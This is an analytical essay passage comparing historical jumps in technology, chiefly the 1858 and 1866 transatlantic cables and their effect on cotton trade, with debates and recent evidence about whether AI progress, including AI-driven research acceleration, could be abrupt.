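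For the intercontinental missile of 1957, range and speed are directly linked. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can go far only if it starts fast. On a flat Earth without air, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v has a range of v² ÷ g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It moves over the ground at v ÷ √2. Combining the two gives:

ground speed = √(g × range ÷ 2)

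For a range of 1,600 miles (about 2,575 kilometers), this comes to 3,550 meters per second, or roughly the 7,000 knots that Grace gives. Aircraft had reached only 288 knots and were gaining about 18 a year, so even a missile that could barely cover that range had to be more than 350 years ahead of the aircraft trend. The actual missile flew faster and was about 500 years ahead. Grace notes that the jump was not inevitable, because aircraft might have improved as quickly as rockets. But someone following both trends could have predicted it.

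The telegraph partly fits this pattern. It too was faster than ships long before it could cross the ocean. Only its limited range delayed the jump in transatlantic message speed from the 1840s to 1858.

The width of the Atlantic helps explain the size of the jump for airplanes, which built up their lead over ships while they were gaining the range to cross, but it does not explain the telegraph's jump. The telegraph had an enormous lead from the start, and crossing the ocean reduced it. Under Thomson's square law, a message takes four times as long to cover twice the distance, so its speed is halved. An airplane loses far less speed on a longer flight. The telegraph's jump over ships would have been larger if the Atlantic had been as narrow as the Black Sea.

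### Could anyone have predicted it?

By the end of 1856, an observer could have predicted that a working cable would be far faster than a ship. Thomson's law, applied to the Black Sea line's five words a minute, gave about 0.14 words a minute for a cable six times as long. At that rate a 25-word message would take three hours, a speed of roughly 630 knots, or 45 times that of the best steamship. Thomson's later, more optimistic estimate of one letter every 3.5 seconds gave about 14,000 knots for 140 characters, nearly 1,000 times the steamship's speed. The two cables' actual speeds, 455 and 35,381 knots, fell outside this range, but even the lower estimate implied a jump of thousands of years of progress on AI Impacts' linear method.

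Predicting the date was harder. The longest undersea line grew from 70 miles in 1853 to about 300 in 1855. If length had kept multiplying at that rate, it would have reached 2,000 miles in late 1857 or 1858. This matches what happened, but two data points are very weak evidence of a trend, and both lines were in shallower water. Engineers also failed several times to lay cables in the deep water between Sardinia and North Africa.

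People at the time acted as though a cable was possible but uncertain. At a meeting in Liverpool in November 1856, Field told investors that a letter to New Orleans and its answer took 40 days, whereas a telegram would reach America at an earlier local time than it had left England. Many merchants subscribed. Yet in the summer of 1858, weeks before the first cable worked, the British government renewed Cunard's mail contract for ten years. Investors then lost about £500,000 on the Atlantic cable and £800,000 on one through the Red Sea. An American company spent $3 million on an overland telegraph through Alaska and Siberia, and abandoned it when the 1866 cable succeeded.

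Chance and persistence could easily have moved the date of the first cable by years. Grace thinks Field alone may have done so, but that he made little difference to the size of the jump. The ship speed record was rising by only a fifth of a knot a year, so if the cable had arrived ten years later, ships would have been about two knots faster.

### What the cable was worth to cotton merchants

The 1858 cable made the larger of the two jumps in message speed, measured in years of progress, but it brought merchants almost no benefit because it was too slow for commerce and failed within weeks. The 1866 cable did affect trade. In *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, Steinwender (2018) measured its effect on cotton, which made up more than half of American exports. Merchants who bought cotton in New York to ship to Liverpool had to guess what price it would sell for on arrival. Before the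 cable, they based the guess on Liverpool prices that were about ten days old.

She collected daily figures from the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury* for 604 working days, from a year before the cable opened to a year after. The newspapers listed prices for the same grade of cotton in both cities, as well as shipments, freight rates and the date of the latest news from across the ocean. She could therefore tell what merchants knew each day.

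| Daily average | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest Liverpool news in New York (working days) | 10.03 | 1.31 |
| Liverpool price minus New York price (pence per pound) | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Exports from New York to Liverpool (bales) | 460 | 632 |

The average price gap fell by 35 percent and its variance by 93 percent. Exports rose by 37 percent and became more variable, because merchants could respond to changes in demand sooner.

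The differences between the two years could have causes other than the cable, especially as the first year began three months after the Civil War ended. When Steinwender controlled for freight costs and the supply of cotton, her estimate of the fall in the price gap hardly changed. The rise in exports is less certain, with her estimates ranging from 130 to 470 extra bales a day depending on what she controls for.

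Her best evidence that the cable caused the change is that New York prices followed the latest Liverpool price known in New York. In the year before the cable, they followed the price brought by the latest steamer and did not respond to the previous day's Liverpool price, which had not yet reached New York. Afterward, they followed the telegraphed price and did not respond to the older one that a steamer would have brought. Bad weather delayed some steamers, which provided another check. Across both years, each extra day of delay was associated with a rise of about 23 percent in the variance of the price gap. The effect was smaller and less certain when she separated it from the general difference between the two years.

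Steinwender then estimated how much the old delays had cost. When merchants ship too little cotton, Liverpool mills pay more for the next bale than it would cost to supply, and when they ship too much, the reverse happens. With straight supply and demand curves, the loss is at least:

(price gap after transport costs)² ÷ (2 × (slope of demand + slope of supply))

Because the formula squares the gap, a few large mistakes cost more than many small ones. The cable mostly prevented the large ones, and about three-quarters of the benefit came from the lower variance. She puts the total gain at about 8 percent of the yearly value of American cotton exports, with a plausible range of 4 to 13 percent. The improvement in prices was comparable to abolishing a 7 percent tariff.

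In knots, the 1866 cable was 2,500 times as fast as the best steamship of 1856. The age of the news fell by a factor of less than eight, because operators had to resend each message at several stations along the way. Cotton still crossed by ship. Merchants also had reasons not to rely on telegrams alone. Laakso reports that the Liverpool firm Rathbone Brothers sent no more than £40,000 of orders in any one telegram, for fear of costly errors, and that its New York agent suspected speculators of falsifying news of corn prices. Firms sent short orders by cable and, as before, sent explanations and documents in letters by steamer.

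Steinwender's study covers only cotton, and its two years of data end before merchants developed the trade in cotton futures that the telegraph made practical. *Information Flows and Global Capital Allocation* (Wache 2023) estimates that the spread of telegraph cables around the world more than doubled the flow of British capital to the places they connected. Telegraph companies may have built lines to places that were already attracting investment, so Wache used the ruggedness of the sea bed to estimate the cables' effect, since it made some places harder to reach for reasons unrelated to their economies.

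Neither study measures the benefit in years of earlier progress. For cotton, no one can calculate this from daily prices, because newspapers did not print them before the Civil War. The price gap narrowed suddenly in the summer of 1866, but there is no long earlier trend to compare that with.

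## What the cables can and cannot say about abrupt progress in AI

AI Impacts studied the cables as part of an argument with two premises: technological trends sometimes jump, and AI progress is a technological trend like the others. If both are true, the frequency of past jumps gives a starting estimate of how likely a jump in AI progress is.

The estimate affects what people should prepare for. AI Impacts thinks that if advanced AI arrived in a large jump, it would probably come sooner than forecasters predicted, surprise more people and shift more power. In that case, researchers would do better to study how to prepare and what warning signs to look for than to project when current trends will reach human-level ability.

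### How often past trends jumped

Twelve of the 38 trends in the survey (32 percent) had at least one large robust discontinuity. Ten events, including the two telegraph cables, caused all of these discontinuities.

The 32 percent figure counts a jump at any point in the period studied, which for some trends was centuries long, so it is little help in predicting what will happen at a particular moment. AI Impacts also calculated that the average trend had 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, or about a 1 percent chance per decade, though trends that span thousands of years with hardly any data lower this number. About 14 percent of the total progress in an average trend came from large robust discontinuities, and Grace treats this share as the chance that a trend reaches any given level through such a jump. This figure is more useful for AI, because the question is usually how AI will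 reach one particular level, human ability.

Because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, these percentages are probably too high for technology in general. But they studied some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps, which would make the percentages too low.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate how common discontinuities are from a less selected sample. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the list. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 4 in 50, which he rounded up to 10 percent. Leaving out printing, the technologies with big jumps took an average of 88 years to produce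 one, counting from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. That suggests roughly a 1 percent chance per year for a technology that has a big jump at all.

A researcher from AI Impacts compared the two lists. Of the technologies on both, Sempere had marked seven as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large robust discontinuities in three of those seven. At that rate, about 5 of his 50 entries would have such discontinuities, which is close to his own guess. But some of his entries, such as robotics, are whole fields, and the jump could come from any of the many technologies in them. The rate for a single technology should therefore be lower.

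Another objection to applying the estimate to AI is that a field can jump at some point in its history without jumping near the level that matters. Someone could accept Sempere's 24 percent and still give only a 5 percent chance of a jump just as AI reaches human-level ability. Sempere put the chance of a large robust discontinuity somewhere in AI at about 30 percent, but said he had not reached that number in a principled way.

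### Which kinds of trend jumped

AI Impacts also sorted its trends by what they measured. Some trends track a feature, which is one good quality of a product, such as a ship's size. Others track a performance measure, which is close to the purpose of the activity, such as how much cotton one person can gin in a day.

| Type of measure | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large ones per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
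| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Transatlantic message speed had three large jumps and the performance measures had none, so message speed must be one of the product features. This fits the experience of the cotton merchants, for whom the age of the news improved far less than the speed in knots.

The contrast between performance trends and product features is weaker than it looks. Only six trends were for performance, and they had two jumps. At least half of the 73 jumps in product features came from two measures of warship size and four measures of structure height, which overlapped, so one tall building could count several times.

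If the pattern holds for AI, a single ability is more likely to jump than overall usefulness is. That is only partly reassuring, because some single abilities matter a great deal. For example, a sudden gain in predicting geopolitics would be more worrying than one in diagnosing cancer.

Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. Those 14 were among 20 trends that had a discontinuity of any kind. For example, the record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that someone should check. If it is right, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon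 afterward.

### What the first versions were like

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) drew on the same research to describe four patterns in how major technologies tend to arrive. He uses the telegraph cable or the crossing of the Atlantic as an example of each.

Korzekwa finds that the first version of a technology is almost always terrible, as the 1858 cable was. The first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. He attributes this to inventors racing to a milestone and giving up everything it doesn't require. For example, Alcock and Brown's bomber needed range but didn't need to carry bombs.

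Improvement tends to speed up after a new technology replaces an old one. Sailing ships took roughly 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic, steamships took about 50, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40. This is probably because a new device has many easy improvements left to make, and people learn from using it. Computer hardware is a counterexample, since it kept improving smoothly through several changes of technology.

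Major advances tend to follow a period of rapid progress. The telegraph and the airplane both first crossed the Atlantic during the roughly one hundred years when steamships cut the crossing time by three quarters. Korzekwa thinks this pattern may only reflect the general acceleration of technology at the time.

Experts also tend to disagree about a new technology until it works, as Thomson and Whitehouse did. Korzekwa blames the cable's failure on such disagreements, which is more than Hunt's evidence supports. His other examples are better, such as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists disagreed widely about how powerful the bomb would be, and some expected it not to work at all.

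Korzekwa expects that, if AI follows these patterns, important new abilities will first appear in systems that work poorly and then improve very quickly. Progress just before a new ability appears would be more likely to be accelerating than stagnant. He also expects AI researchers to keep disputing whether an ability is feasible, and which methods could produce it, until someone demonstrates it. The weak first version would give people a warning, but they might have little time to act on it.

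The main exception is the atomic bomb, which was devastating on first use. Scarce materials and wartime urgency made its builders solve the practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa thinks a multibillion-dollar effort could likewise produce an important AI system whose first version is dangerous. He was thinking of a government project, but AI companies now spend that much too.

He gives about even odds that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong. He also accepted a reader's objection that his examples came largely from a search for sudden jumps, and that AI may never have a clear "first version". A company that releases a slightly better model every few months has no date comparable to August 5, 1858, when the first transatlantic cable was completed.

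### Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether AI is a special case

The second premise, that AI is a trend like the others, is at the center of a long dispute between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both expect AI to improve extremely fast once it can do AI research better than people can, but they disagree about what happens before then.

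Christiano expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years, because when many people compete to improve something valuable, somebody usually finds and sells a slightly worse version first. New methods replace older ones, but they usually start out worse and overtake them gradually. He guesses that big jumps account for around 10 percent of progress, measured in ratios, on problems people care about. AI Impacts' comparable figure is 16 percent, but it picked trends because they looked jumpy, so he has no reason to raise his guess based on its survey.

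Yudkowsky thinks intelligence may have a threshold, where a small final change makes a mind far more capable. He points out that humans share most of their DNA with chimpanzees, yet only humans build cities and rockets. He also argues that an AI improving its own design changes the process that produces progress, so earlier growth curves are a poor guide. He thinks such a system would either run out of improvements quickly or advance very rapidly, and that steady progress is unlikely.

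Christiano answers the first argument by pointing out that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI developers work directly on making their systems useful. The second argument does not establish when self-improvement begins to matter. If weak systems speed up research a little and better ones speed it up more, progress accelerates without a sudden break. Yudkowsky therefore needs a reason to think self-improvement would go from nearly useless to explosive over a small range of ability.

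The 1858 cable is consistent with both views. Few people were working on the problem, and a single underfunded company made the attempt, so Christiano's argument from competition does not rule out a jump. A cable was also useless until it crossed the whole ocean, which resembles the threshold Yudkowsky has in mind. The cable can't settle whether AI has a similar threshold. Competition among AI companies is intense, which favors Christiano's view, but nuclear weapons jumped despite an enormous effort because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material.

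One critic of the debate objects that a historian with enough old records can make almost any change look gradual by finding some quantity that rose smoothly, even if hardly anyone was watching it at the time. The critic would instead ask whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. For example, the increasingly long undersea lines in Europe were no use to a New York cotton merchant before the summer of 1866.

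### A threshold in AI, with invented numbers

Steady progress in AI could produce a jump in the same way as the airplane's growing range did. Suppose a task takes a skilled person eight hours and consists of 100 steps. An AI system can run through all of them in ten minutes, but one wrong step ruins the result. Its error rate per step halves every six months. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing correctly is:

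(1 − error rate per step)¹⁰⁰

A firm that can't check the work will use the system only once its chance of success reaches 90 percent. Another firm can check a finished job in one hour, and has a person redo the whole task if the work fails the check. Its average time per task is ten minutes, plus one hour, plus eight hours multiplied by the chance of failure. It uses the system as soon as this average falls below eight hours.

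| Month | Errors per step | Chance of success | Time without checking | Average time with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 13% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 6 | 1% | 37% | 8 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 12 | 0.5% | 61% | 8 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 18 | 0.25% | 78% | 8 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 24 | 0.125% | 88% | 8 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 30 | 0.0625% | 94% | 10 minutes | 1.7 hours |

The first firm's work becomes 48 times as fast within six months, after two years of no change. AI Impacts' method could not express this jump as a number of years of earlier progress, because the earlier rate of progress was zero. Yet anyone tracking the error rate could have predicted the jump.

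The second firm experiences no such jump, because it can benefit from an unreliable system. Christiano's view is therefore more likely to hold when work is easy to check. Many software tasks are easy to check by running the program, while a business plan may take years to prove wrong.

### How AI's own trends have moved

Progress was smooth in both of the AI cases that AI Impacts studied. The rating of the best chess program, on a list kept by a Swedish computer chess association, never jumped ten or more years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. Grace found the trend so regular that she noticed a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of it. In image recognition, AlexNet was also less than ten years ahead of the trend. These are only two cases, and both predate today's general-purpose models.

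As with the cables, the size of a jump in AI depends on the trend chosen for comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's new model 53 points on an index that combines several tests. That is 23 points above Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash series, 12 above its best Flash model, and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A customer who used only Google's larger models saw a large jump, but AI Impacts counts only new records, so by its rule Argon made no progress.

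AI could also be speeding up its own development. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. AI was taking over some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the quality and pace of four Gemini 4 releases between October 13 and November 18. That is a larger role than the October report described, but the two accounts may be compatible, since the October report assessed only the first of those models and "a major factor" could mean many things.

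METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found a clearer acceleration at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's November report, which found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR used an index from the research group Epoch AI and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own work on AI research. It found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

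Thirteen months at double speed put progress about 13 months ahead of the old trend, or between 4 and 26 months across METR's range. By AI Impacts' measure, that is far short of even a moderate discontinuity, and the lead built up gradually over a series of models.

Years of progress are a poor unit for a field that moves this fast, though. If an ability doubles every year, a ten-year jump makes it about 1,000 times better than expected, and a large discontinuity, of 100 years, would require a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, one participant considered a secret trillion-dollar AI project at a time when the largest known ones cost about $100 million. Even that 10,000-fold increase in spending would have been less than four years ahead of the trend, because the computing power used for the largest models was then doubling every few months.

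AI could also change the world very quickly without any discontinuity. If the rate that METR measured kept doubling every year, AI would be ten years ahead of the 2024–25 trend in a little over two years, even if no single model made a jump.

A threshold could still lie ahead, at the point where AI can do research without people. If AI made nine-tenths of the work instant but people still had to do the rest at their old pace, research could go at most ten times as fast. Automating the last tenth would remove that limit. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could complete a research project on their own. The agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15 percent of that technique's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These early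 results cover only one human invention, so they give no trend for predicting when agents will match it.
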